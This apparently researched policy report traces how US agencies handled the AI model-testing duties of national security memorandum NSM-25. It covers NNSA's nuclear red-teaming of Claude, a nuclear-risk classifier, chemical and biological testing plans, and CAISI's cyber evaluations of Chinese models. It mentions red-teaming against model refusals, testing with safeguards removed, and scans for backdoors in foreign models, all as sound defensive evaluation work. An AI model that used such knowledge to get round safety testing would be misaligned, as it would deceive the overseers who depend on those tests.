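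Press reports from 2026 show that the AI Security Center's staff had experience of assessing models. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, set up a task force with the NSA to study how commercial models could run safely on top secret networks. The Decoder, citing Politico, reported that most of the technical expertise would come from the center. Checking whether the government can safely use a model is a different task from checking whether a criminal or a foreign state could misuse it, and NSM-25 also treated them separately.

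The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, came closest to discussing the subject in August 2026, 18 months after the deadline. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes him telling a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. The article also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, partly to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

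That is close to the testing the memorandum called for, because it measures how much a model helps a skilled attacker. But the account describes the NSA trying out a tool for its own use after NSM-25 had ended, and one experiment is not a system for testing new models quickly. A June 2026 executive order also told national security agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If the NSA already had a complete set, the order would have been partly redundant, although the White House may have wanted new tests for more capable models.

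The cyber task therefore gets the label "no public record".

### Nuclear tests before the memorandum

Much more is public about nuclear testing, some of which took place before NSM-25. Days after Biden signed the memorandum, the White House published a list of achievements for the first anniversary of Executive Order 14110. It reported that the Energy Department had expanded its testbeds, which are computing set-ups for trying out AI systems, and had already used its tools to test models for nuclear risk. The White House did not name the models.

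One of the models was almost certainly Claude 3 Sonnet. NNSA staff had been red-teaming it since April 2024, six months before the memorandum, to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic revealed this in November in Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run through February 2025 and include the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

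These tests began independently of NSM-25. NNSA's new task was to expand a pilot with one company into a permanent service that could test many models quickly.

### The four parts of the nuclear testing capability

The Energy Department welcomed the assignment the day after Biden signed the memorandum. In the department's statement, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, said the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential effects. *AI*, a web page about the department's national security work, describes NNSA's leading role in almost the same words but gives no examples of tests.

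By 21 February 2025, the department had to seek to develop a capability with four parts. The first was computing facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use "restricted data", the legal term for information about designing and making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Testers need this information to check whether a model's answers about weapons are correct.

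NNSA had access to at least one classified facility before the memorandum, since it had already tested Claude in a top secret environment. Axios reported that Anthropic had used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, so Amazon may have run that environment. Nothing public shows whether the tests used restricted data.

The second part was a set of automated evaluations, in which software asks the model questions and grades its answers. NNSA had to update these regularly. Few people understand nuclear weapons well enough to judge a model's answers, so automation is probably the only way to test many models quickly. NNSA has not published any automated nuclear tests or said that it has any.

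NNSA also needed an interface for human red-teamers. Its staff must have had some way to prompt Claude, because Anthropic says they red-teamed its models for a year in a secure environment. They may have used a tool that Anthropic or Amazon supplied. The memorandum seems to mean a more general interface that testers could use with any model.

The last part was the technical and legal means to move models into these facilities quickly and securely. Proprietary models are harder to transfer than open-weight ones because their weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. The government, in turn, worries that records of the tests could reveal nuclear secrets to the company.

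The work with Anthropic shows that NNSA could get secure access to one company's models, but there is no comparable evidence for other companies. OpenAI said in December 2024 that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement, which suggests that the department had not done such an evaluation of o1.

### A nuclear classifier for Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after Trump took office. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

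Anthropic built the classifier from a list of warning signs that NNSA had drawn up after a year of red-teaming. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements. This let them test the classifier without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over users' conversations.

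The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful ((1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73). Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the test is weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms in use. When Anthropic tried it on some of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

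The classifier does not fulfil any of NNSA's tasks with deadlines, because it monitors users' questions and does not measure what information a model can provide. It is still the best public evidence that NNSA's testing led a company to change its product. Anthropic said it was continuing to work with NNSA on evaluations, so the testing had continued for at least seven months after the transition.

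### Budget requests and a shortage of computing

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which explains the department's budget request for the year from October 2025, lists an NNSA plan to develop and keep experts for "timely evaluations" of frontier models. The evaluations, at suitable levels of classification, would cover the models' nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", the same phrase NSM-25 uses to describe the first nuclear evaluation. NNSA was evidently still planning for the memorandum's task about five months into Trump's term.

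In the same request, the Department of Energy asked for money to "maintain" a framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. It called the framework comprehensive, scalable and repeatable. The word "maintain" implies that the framework already existed, so NNSA probably had a working method by mid-2025. The request gives no completion date, so it does not show whether the method met the February deadline.

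The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* repeats the plan for timely evaluations and proposes to "advance" the framework. It names Nuclear Threat Science, a small NNSA programme, as the lead for understanding how AI affects the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme would use classified computing facilities and study both open and proprietary models.

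AI also became more prominent in the Department of Energy's requests for extra money. For 2026, the department asked for $89.8 million more for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, the wider programme that includes Nuclear Threat Science, and did not mention AI when explaining the increase. A year later it asked for a further $152.2 million, partly to study whether AI tools could undermine the current rules for protecting nuclear information, for example by helping an adversary use openly available computer codes.

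A separate funding request suggests that NNSA could not yet test models quickly. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies, began a $28.4 million investment in NNSA in December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats".

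NNSA had a reason to stress its shortcomings, because it was asking for money to fix them. The AI part of the project also includes building and deploying NNSA's own models, and the money is shared with wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing radiation emergencies. But NSM-25 called for "rapid" testing, and NNSA stated directly that it could not do this. That statement is also compatible with the budget requests, since NNSA could have had experts and a sound method but too little computing power to test models quickly.

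On this evidence, NNSA had a basic capability before the memorandum and improved it afterwards, but by the end of 2025 it probably had not completed the version NSM-25 describes. The full capability is labeled "no public record". The memorandum only required the department to "seek to develop" the capability, which it clearly did, so not completing it would not breach the memorandum.

### The first nuclear evaluation

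By 22 April 2025, the Energy Department had to use the new capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA getting access to it. The tests had to cover the model as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. Fine-tuning means training a model further on specialised material. It matters because someone who obtained a model's weights could fine-tune it on nuclear physics texts.

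The pilot with Anthropic is the obvious candidate for meeting this requirement. NNSA tested a frontier model for nuclear risk in a classified setting, and if the pilot kept to its schedule, it ended almost two months before the deadline. If the clause had required only a nuclear evaluation of a frontier model by April 2025, there would be a good case that it was met.

Public information does not show whether NNSA met the 30-day limit. The pilot had already run for seven months when Anthropic announced it, and was due to continue for more than three months. NNSA could have completed a quick first evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 30 days, but neither it nor Anthropic has said when NNSA received the model or reached its first conclusions. There is also no public evidence on whether NNSA fine-tuned the model. NNSA could have skipped fine-tuning if it considered that step inappropriate,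 and would have needed Anthropic's help to do it because Claude's weights are not public.

The time limit mattered because companies were releasing new models every few months, so an evaluation that took most of a year would often describe a model that people had stopped using. "No public record" is therefore the right label for the first evaluation as the memorandum defined it, even though NNSA did test Claude.

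### The nuclear assessment for the President

The department's first assessment for the President was due on 21 July 2025. It had to summarise the findings of each nuclear evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. Those 12 months began in July 2024, so the department could have included most of its work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it treated the pilot as one of the evaluations that the memorandum required.

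The White House text specifically mentions one kind of corrective action, preventing the disclosure of restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Lawyers usually read that law as making nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model trained only on public sources might combine them into information the government considers secret. The company might not know that its product could produce restricted data, because its staff would not have the clearance needed to recognise it.

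Nothing public shows that the department sent an assessment. Anthropic's account of the classifier, published a month after the due date, does not mention one, but a company would not normally know what an agency had told the President. The label is therefore "no public record". As with US AISI's report to the President, the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nothing was sent.

### What secrecy hides

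Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude gave NNSA's testers anything dangerous. Anthropic withheld the findings in 2024, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In 2025, Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. NNSA and Anthropic might have built the classifier in response to a serious problem or as a precaution against future models, so its existence does not show whether the tests found anything dangerous.

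Outsiders also cannot judge how demanding the tests were. A model might do well in a nuclear test because it knows little, because it refuses to answer, or because the testers did not try hard enough to get round its refusals. US AISI and UK AISI published enough detail about their tests of Claude and o1 for readers to find errors and question some of the comparisons, but NNSA's tests have not had this scrutiny.

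There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. If NNSA published the questions a model had answered correctly, it would confirm which of the model's statements about nuclear weapons were true. This concern applies less strongly to model names and test dates. Anthropic disclosed that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and the disclosure apparently did no harm. Publishing the dates when NNSA received each model and finished its first evaluation would be enough to show whether the department had met the 30-day limit.

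## Chemical and biological testing tasks

NNSA was already testing Claude for nuclear risk when Biden signed NSM-25, but US AISI was still asking outsiders how to assess models on chemistry and biology. It published a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), on 4 October 2024, 20 days before the memorandum, and NIST took comments until 3 December.

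The request covered general models trained on chemical or biological data, as well as specialised tools that design proteins or small molecules, assemble genomes, or simulate and run experiments. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an AI industry group, quoted this definition in its reply. According to FedScoop, US AISI was concerned that tools that speed up drug discovery could also help someone design a more virulent pathogen or one that evades existing defences.

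The request was not one of the memorandum's tasks and did not complete any of them. US AISI may have used the replies to write the appendix on chemical and biological misuse in the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which it published 43 days after comments closed. But that draft covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and many specialised biology tools are far smaller.

### Why the deadlines were later

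The later dates may reflect the preliminary steps NSM-25 set for chemical and biological testing, although the memorandum gives no reason for the dates. For cyber and nuclear risks, it put one agency in charge of each and gave that agency 120 days to build a way of testing models. For chemical and biological risks, it first required a plan from three agencies by day 210, then a pilot project from the Energy Department by day 270, and it set no date for an actual classified test.

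The wording also suggests that no classified testing programme was ready. The White House text refers to "future" evaluations and requires Homeland Security to help judge whether "proposed" ones are feasible. However, it also requires the government to "advance" such evaluations, so some early work may already have existed.

No agency was the obvious one to take charge, because expertise on biological and chemical threats is spread across the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and health departments. The science was also young. The Frontier Model Forum described its suggestions for assessing these models as "initial viewpoints".

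The later dates applied only to classified work. US AISI ran unclassified biology tests on Claude and o1 before the transition, but left the most sensitive questions to the classified programme.

### The roadmap

The roadmap, due on 22 May 2025, had to consider four subjects:

- the scope, scale and priority of classified evaluations;
- safeguards to ensure that nobody mistakes evaluations and simulations for the development of offensive weapons;
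- safeguards for tests that use sensitive or classified information;
- how to keep the testing going over time.

The second subject matters because the United States has joined treaties that ban developing biological and chemical weapons. If government scientists secretly asked a model to make a virus more infectious, then checked whether its design would work, a foreign government that learned of this could reasonably suspect a weapons programme. American officials could not easily prove otherwise without revealing the tests.

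Biology makes this problem worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that scientists would have to make and test an AI-generated design to know whether it had any practical use. Making and testing a dangerous pathogen could be hard to distinguish from weapons development, so the roadmap needed to specify where testing should stop. Testers could have experts judge a model's answers on paper, or use harmless stand-ins, as UK AISI did with Claude. Both methods are safer than making the pathogen, but they leave more doubt about what the model can do.

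The third subject raises a problem similar to the one NNSA faced with nuclear secrets. A good set of test questions would reveal which steps in making a weapon the government considers hardest, and therefore what help an attacker most needs. The agencies had to keep those questions from the company that made the model, and probably from most of their own staff.

Homeland Security had a continuing duty to support this work, including by advising other agencies on reducing the risks. Its experts had helped with the biology part of the o1 test, which was similar but unclassified.

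TRAINS was a convenient forum for the Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI to write the roadmap, because its members included all three and the Defense Department, which they had to consult. Whether they wrote it is unknown. The Congressional Research Service's overview of federal work on AI and biosecurity, updated in November 2026, does not mention a roadmap. This is weak evidence that none was written, because the agencies were required to share the roadmap only with the National Security Advisor and the overview does not try to list classified programmes. The provisional label for both the roadmap and Homeland Security's support for classified tests is "no public record".

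### The Energy Department's pilot project

The pilot project was due on 21 July 2025, 60 days after the roadmap. The Energy Department had to provide expertise, infrastructure and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests in this area". A working facility with suitable staff would have met this requirement, even if it had not yet tested a model.

NNSA had already tested Claude in a top secret environment, and the department could have used some of the same arrangements for moving models and protecting questions in chemistry and biology. Its national laboratories also had relevant scientists. But NNSA later complained that its limited computing prevented rapid nuclear evaluations, which suggests that it had little capacity to spare.

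The closest known budget line is the department's 2027 request for Nuclear Threat Science, whose work on AI and weapons of mass destruction would normally include chemical and biological weapons. But a request for 2027 funding cannot show that a chemical and biological pilot existed by July 2025. The provisional label is "no public record".

Two days after the pilot was due, Trump's White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. The biosecurity part, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions build and maintain AI evaluations related to national security. These could include the tests that the roadmap was meant to plan. But the biosecurity part sets no deadline and does not mention a roadmap, a pilot or classified facilities, so it neither completes nor cancels those tasks. The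 Energy Department's duty remained in force until Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### Standards for publishing biological and chemical models

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, had until 22 April 2025 to "seek to convene" research institutions and publishers to develop voluntary standards for publishing computational models, data sets and methods that someone could misuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) omits the words "seek to", which makes the duty sound firmer than it was.

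There is good evidence that the meeting took place. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, held a workshop on the subject on 3 and 4 April 2025, ending 18 days before the deadline. They list NSF as the sponsor. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that the workshop brought together 250 participants from government, industry, universities, publishing and other organisations. "In silico" research is done on a computer.

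NSM-25 may not have prompted the workshop. The agenda, in the National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025), traces the project to a May 2024 government policy on dangerous biological research and does not mention the memorandum. That should not disqualify the workshop, because the task describes a meeting without specifying the reason for holding it.

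The workshop did not produce the standards. The proceedings are a factual summary of what individual participants said, and most participants wanted an authoritative working group to take the subject further. Chemistry was also mostly missing, appearing on the agenda only as one of several fields from which biologists might learn.

Many participants favoured a tiered approach, in which researchers share low-risk work openly and high-risk work gets further review and perhaps restricted access. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for some products. He said that a tool for designing biological molecules is hard to release in stages, and that nobody can control who has it once it leaves the laboratory.

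Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan argued that publication is far too late to stop dangerous work. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that gives risky papers extra review, and he said it had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over safety or security concerns. He wanted researchers to learn to recognise such risks before starting a project. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press agreed that assessment should start earlier, but thought journals should still act as gatekeepers. If Imperiale is right, even a full set of publishing standards would have reduced the risk only a little.

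The label is "done later" because NSF only had to seek to convene the meeting, and a suitable meeting took place on time. If the task was meant to produce standards, the workshop only began that work.

On 5 May 2025, a month after the workshop, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the May 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late and 45 days after NSM-25 ended. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on research that could make a biological agent more dangerous. This brief advice on handling manuscripts overlaps with the publishing task, but it doesn't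 set standards for releasing models and data.

### Support for screening tools

By 21 June 2025, agencies developing AI systems trained on biological and chemical data had to support the use of computing and AI for biosecurity. The work had to include:

- tools for screening chemical and biological research done on computers;
- algorithms for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar molecules;
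- highly reliable software for new biotechnologies;
- screening of orders or data from cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, and from biofoundries, which build and test organisms with automated equipment;
- ways to reduce the risks, such as medical treatments.

DNA screening is the best developed of these. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. A screening program checks each sequence for signs that it comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and the company checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone might use an AI model to design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any known one. NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss such sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service.

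At least one item on the list was under way before the deadline. At the April 2025 workshop, Brase described a Livermore project that uses computational design to create antibodies to protect soldiers. Livermore is a laboratory of the Energy Department, one of the agencies the task names, so this counts as support for medical treatments. NIST also runs a programme to improve DNA screening standards and study the risks of AI design tools, but the task does not name NIST or its parent, the Commerce Department.

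These projects do not show that agencies supported all five kinds of work by June 2025. The duty applied only "as appropriate", and a grant or some computing time can count as support, so the agencies may well have met it without announcing anything. The provisional label for the task as a whole is "no public record".

DNA screening became a larger part of federal policy under Trump. Executive Order 14292 also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework for screening DNA orders. The AI Action Plan then recommended that institutions with federal research money use only suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also recommended creating a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

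The new screening policy, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use a program verified by NIST to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and must keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

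The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, calls this a workable system but objects that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The group wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market.

NIST will maintain the algorithm for identifying dangerous sequences, a task close to the second item on NSM-25's list. But NSTM-6 replaced the 2024 screening framework, not the task in NSM-25, and NSM-25 had expired five months earlier. NSTM-6 also places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI design tools.

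According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), DNA screening remained a priority after the change of administration partly because both parties saw it as a national security issue. Industry also supported binding rules. No comparable public campaign supported classified tests of AI models.

### Guidance on computational research

The last deadline in section 3.3, 17 April 2026, was for guidance on the benefits and risks of biological and chemical research done on computers.

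Such guidance was needed. At the April 2025 workshop, Brase said that Livermore was extending its safety reviews to computational work. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he added that the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release. University departments probably had the same problem, since they have less experience of handling secrets than a weapons laboratory.

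NSM-25 required the three responsible offices to base their guidance on the May 2024 research policy. Executive Order 14292 then required the science office to revise or replace that policy, and the National Academies describe the policy as rescinded on the day Trump signed the order. Whether or not it was rescinded, the offices had good reason to wait for the new policy, which came out 94 days after the guidance was due.

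The July 2026 policy covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous organism based on a computer's design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. The science office is also to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this group an oversight body, but the policy assigns it only monitoring.

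This policy sets out which computational research the government will not fund, but gives researchers almost no advice on reducing the risks of the work it allows. It also doesn't cover chemical research. It therefore addresses part of the subject but doesn't complete the task, and it came after the memorandum had ended.

The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 overview describes the July policy's treatment of computational research but names no separate guidance. Scientists would need to be able to read such guidance to use it, so its absence from the overview is better evidence that the task was not completed than the absence of a secret roadmap would be. This report labels the guidance task "no public record".

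### The duty to adopt US AISI's guidance

Once US AISI published its safety guidance, agencies that released their own models trained substantially on biological or chemical data had to follow it "as appropriate and feasible". This requirement was most likely to affect the national laboratories, since they build AI systems for science.

On the most natural reading, the duty never began because NIST AI 800-1 remained a draft. If the second draft counts as published guidance, the duty began on 15 January 2025, five days before the presidential transition. Even then, agencies would have had no deadline, and they could have argued that it was not appropriate to adopt a text still open for comment. The label is "no public record", but if the duty never began, no agency could have failed to comply.

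## The testing tasks under the Trump administration

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left NSM-25 in place. Biden's order had called for the memorandum, but the testing tasks were in the memorandum itself, so revoking the order did not cancel them. NSM-25 stayed in force for 501 days under Trump.

### The review of Biden's AI policies

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what the government had done under Biden's revoked order. The review probably covered NSM-25, since section 4.8 of Biden's order had called for the memorandum. NSM-25 remained in force after the review. Trump's own memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinds it by name, which would have been unnecessary if it had already ended.

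Shaw had seen reasons for the testing provisions to survive. National security policy tends to change less than other policy when a new president takes office, and Trump had signed an order in 2019 that required NIST to plan for technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to go first. He also thought that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole memorandum than to repeal only the parts he disliked. Trump repealed all of it more than 16 months into his term.

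### From US AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become CAISI. Three of the institute's deadlines had passed six weeks earlier, and its first report to the President was due seven weeks later. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick said people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His remarks describe US AISI poorly, since its tests were voluntary, its guidance was still a draft, and it had no power to stop a release.

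CAISI kept the job of testing. The Commerce Department's list of the centre's priorities includes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and voluntary agreements with developers, according to a summary by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science and technology policy. A version of the list, with "SI" in place of "AI", was still online in November 2026 on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre probably took this name in September or October 2026, after Trump began calling the technology "super intelligence".

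Much of the list matches section 3.3 of NSM-25. The centre is the industry's main point of contact in the government, and it leads unclassified tests for risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NSM-25 had named the same three subjects plus system autonomy, which the new list omits. The words "such as" mean the centre could still test for autonomy, but it is also supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could discourage tests for hypothetical dangers.

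The list sets no deadlines or minimum number of models to test, and it requires no reports to the President. It also gives the centre work that was not in section 3.3: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors (hidden ways to control or spy on a system) in foreign models, and representing American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

### The AI Action Plan

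The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. By then, twelve of the thirteen deadlines in section 3.3 had passed, leaving only the one for the guidance on computational research.

The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. Agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats would help. These threats include nearly all the dangers in section 3.3 and add explosives. NSM-25 had put the Energy Department in charge of nuclear tests, but the plan gives CAISI the lead for the whole list. This part of the plan doesn't mention classified tests, so its drafters may not have meant to take any work away from the Energy Department.

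The plan also justifies testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so dangers that appear in its models now are likely to appear in those of foreign adversaries soon afterwards. This view gives the government good reason to test foreign models too, and the plan assigns that job to CAISI. It also recommends that CAISI publish research on how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, which section 3.3 did not mention.

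Other recommendations would spread testing skills across the government. CAISI and the rest of NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes. CAISI would also host meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they had learned. NSM-25 had gone further by requiring agencies to send US AISI the results of every safety test within 30 days.

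### Published tests of Chinese models

US AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American models, before their release. CAISI's best-known published evaluations are of Chinese models that were already public. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in autumn 2025 and later Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

The Kimi K2 evaluation included Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that US AISI had used to test Claude and o1. The best model in CAISI's comparison scored 73.5%, according to NIST. In December 2024, o1 had scored 45%, although CAISI may have counted attempts differently. CAISI also scored each model on how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, as the Action Plan had recommended.

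In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST published the results on 1 May, 35 days before Trump rescinded NSM-25.

Apart from cyber, those subjects are almost exactly the four for which US AISI had been due to recommend benchmarks a year earlier. CAISI had also built its own software engineering benchmark, PortBench, and kept it private so that models could not have been trained on the answers. It therefore had a working set of general benchmarks while the memorandum was in force. But using benchmarks in its own tests did not amount to recommending them to others, so the benchmark task keeps the label "drafted only".

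CAISI continued this work after NSM-25 ended. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI the following month. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so people could read about the model's hacking ability before deciding whether to download it.

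One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

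In the other test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

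The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, this test was a better measure of autonomous attacks than the hacking puzzles of 2024. NSM-25 had called for an assessment of that danger, but the test came 48 days after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

It is hard to tell how many American models CAISI tested before release. NIST's list of CAISI news has no report on a pre-release test of an American model after o1, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Kimi K2 evaluation. CAISI did publish scores for American models such as GPT-5.5, but as a comparison for the Chinese models it was evaluating.

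### Work with American developers

Some of CAISI's work with American companies led to changes in their products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released on 25 September, describes how CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made in response. These accounts are much clearer evidence than the published reports on Claude and o1 that government testers suggested fixes, as NSM-25 required.

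NIST added that CAISI had helped American developers in this area "for the last year". The work therefore began around the time of US AISI's agreements with the two companies in August 2024, before Biden signed NSM-25, and continued through the change of administration.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, a month before NSM-25 ended. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may also supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

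At least five major developers now had testing agreements with CAISI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The article quotes CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, calling independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications".

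The centre also took on work that NSM-25 had left to other agencies. In an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, CAISI committed to supporting evaluations of AI when agencies procure it.

### Did CAISI's work rest on the memorandum?

NIST did not present CAISI's work as carrying out NSM-25. Its September 2025 announcement attributed the work with OpenAI and Anthropic to the Action Plan and did not mention the memorandum. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the renegotiated terms to the Action Plan and directives from the Commerce Secretary. By contrast, US AISI had cited NSM-25 both when it launched TRAINS and in the second draft of its guidance.

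CAISI kept testing models without the memorandum, which is the best evidence that it was not testing them only because it was required to. It tested Kimi K3 after June 2026, and its list of duties was still much the same in November.

Much of the work was still what Biden had asked for. CAISI inherited US AISI's agreements, its British partner and most of its subject matter. CAISI could also have completed a task in NSM-25 without acting on the memorandum's authority. A report that it wrote because Lutnick wanted one could still have satisfied the memorandum if it had the right contents and reached the President.

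The memorandum set obligations that the Action Plan did not repeat, including deadlines, a minimum number of tests and reports to the White House. These are also the parts of the memorandum with the least evidence of compliance after April 2025.

### The June 2026 order on early access

Trump returned to the testing of unreleased models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cybersecurity. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things in consultation with NIST and others.

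One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA was supposed to build something very similar by February 2025 under NSM-25.

The other was a voluntary early-access scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any requirement for a licence or approval before release.

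Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The government could therefore have the model for more than 30 days before its public release, or for only a few days if the developer preferred. Some law firms described this timing loosely. For example, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) refers to access 30 days before deployment.

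Morrison Foerster also reports that Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it might make American AI companies less competitive. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the final version a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it saw as an obstacle to AI innovation.

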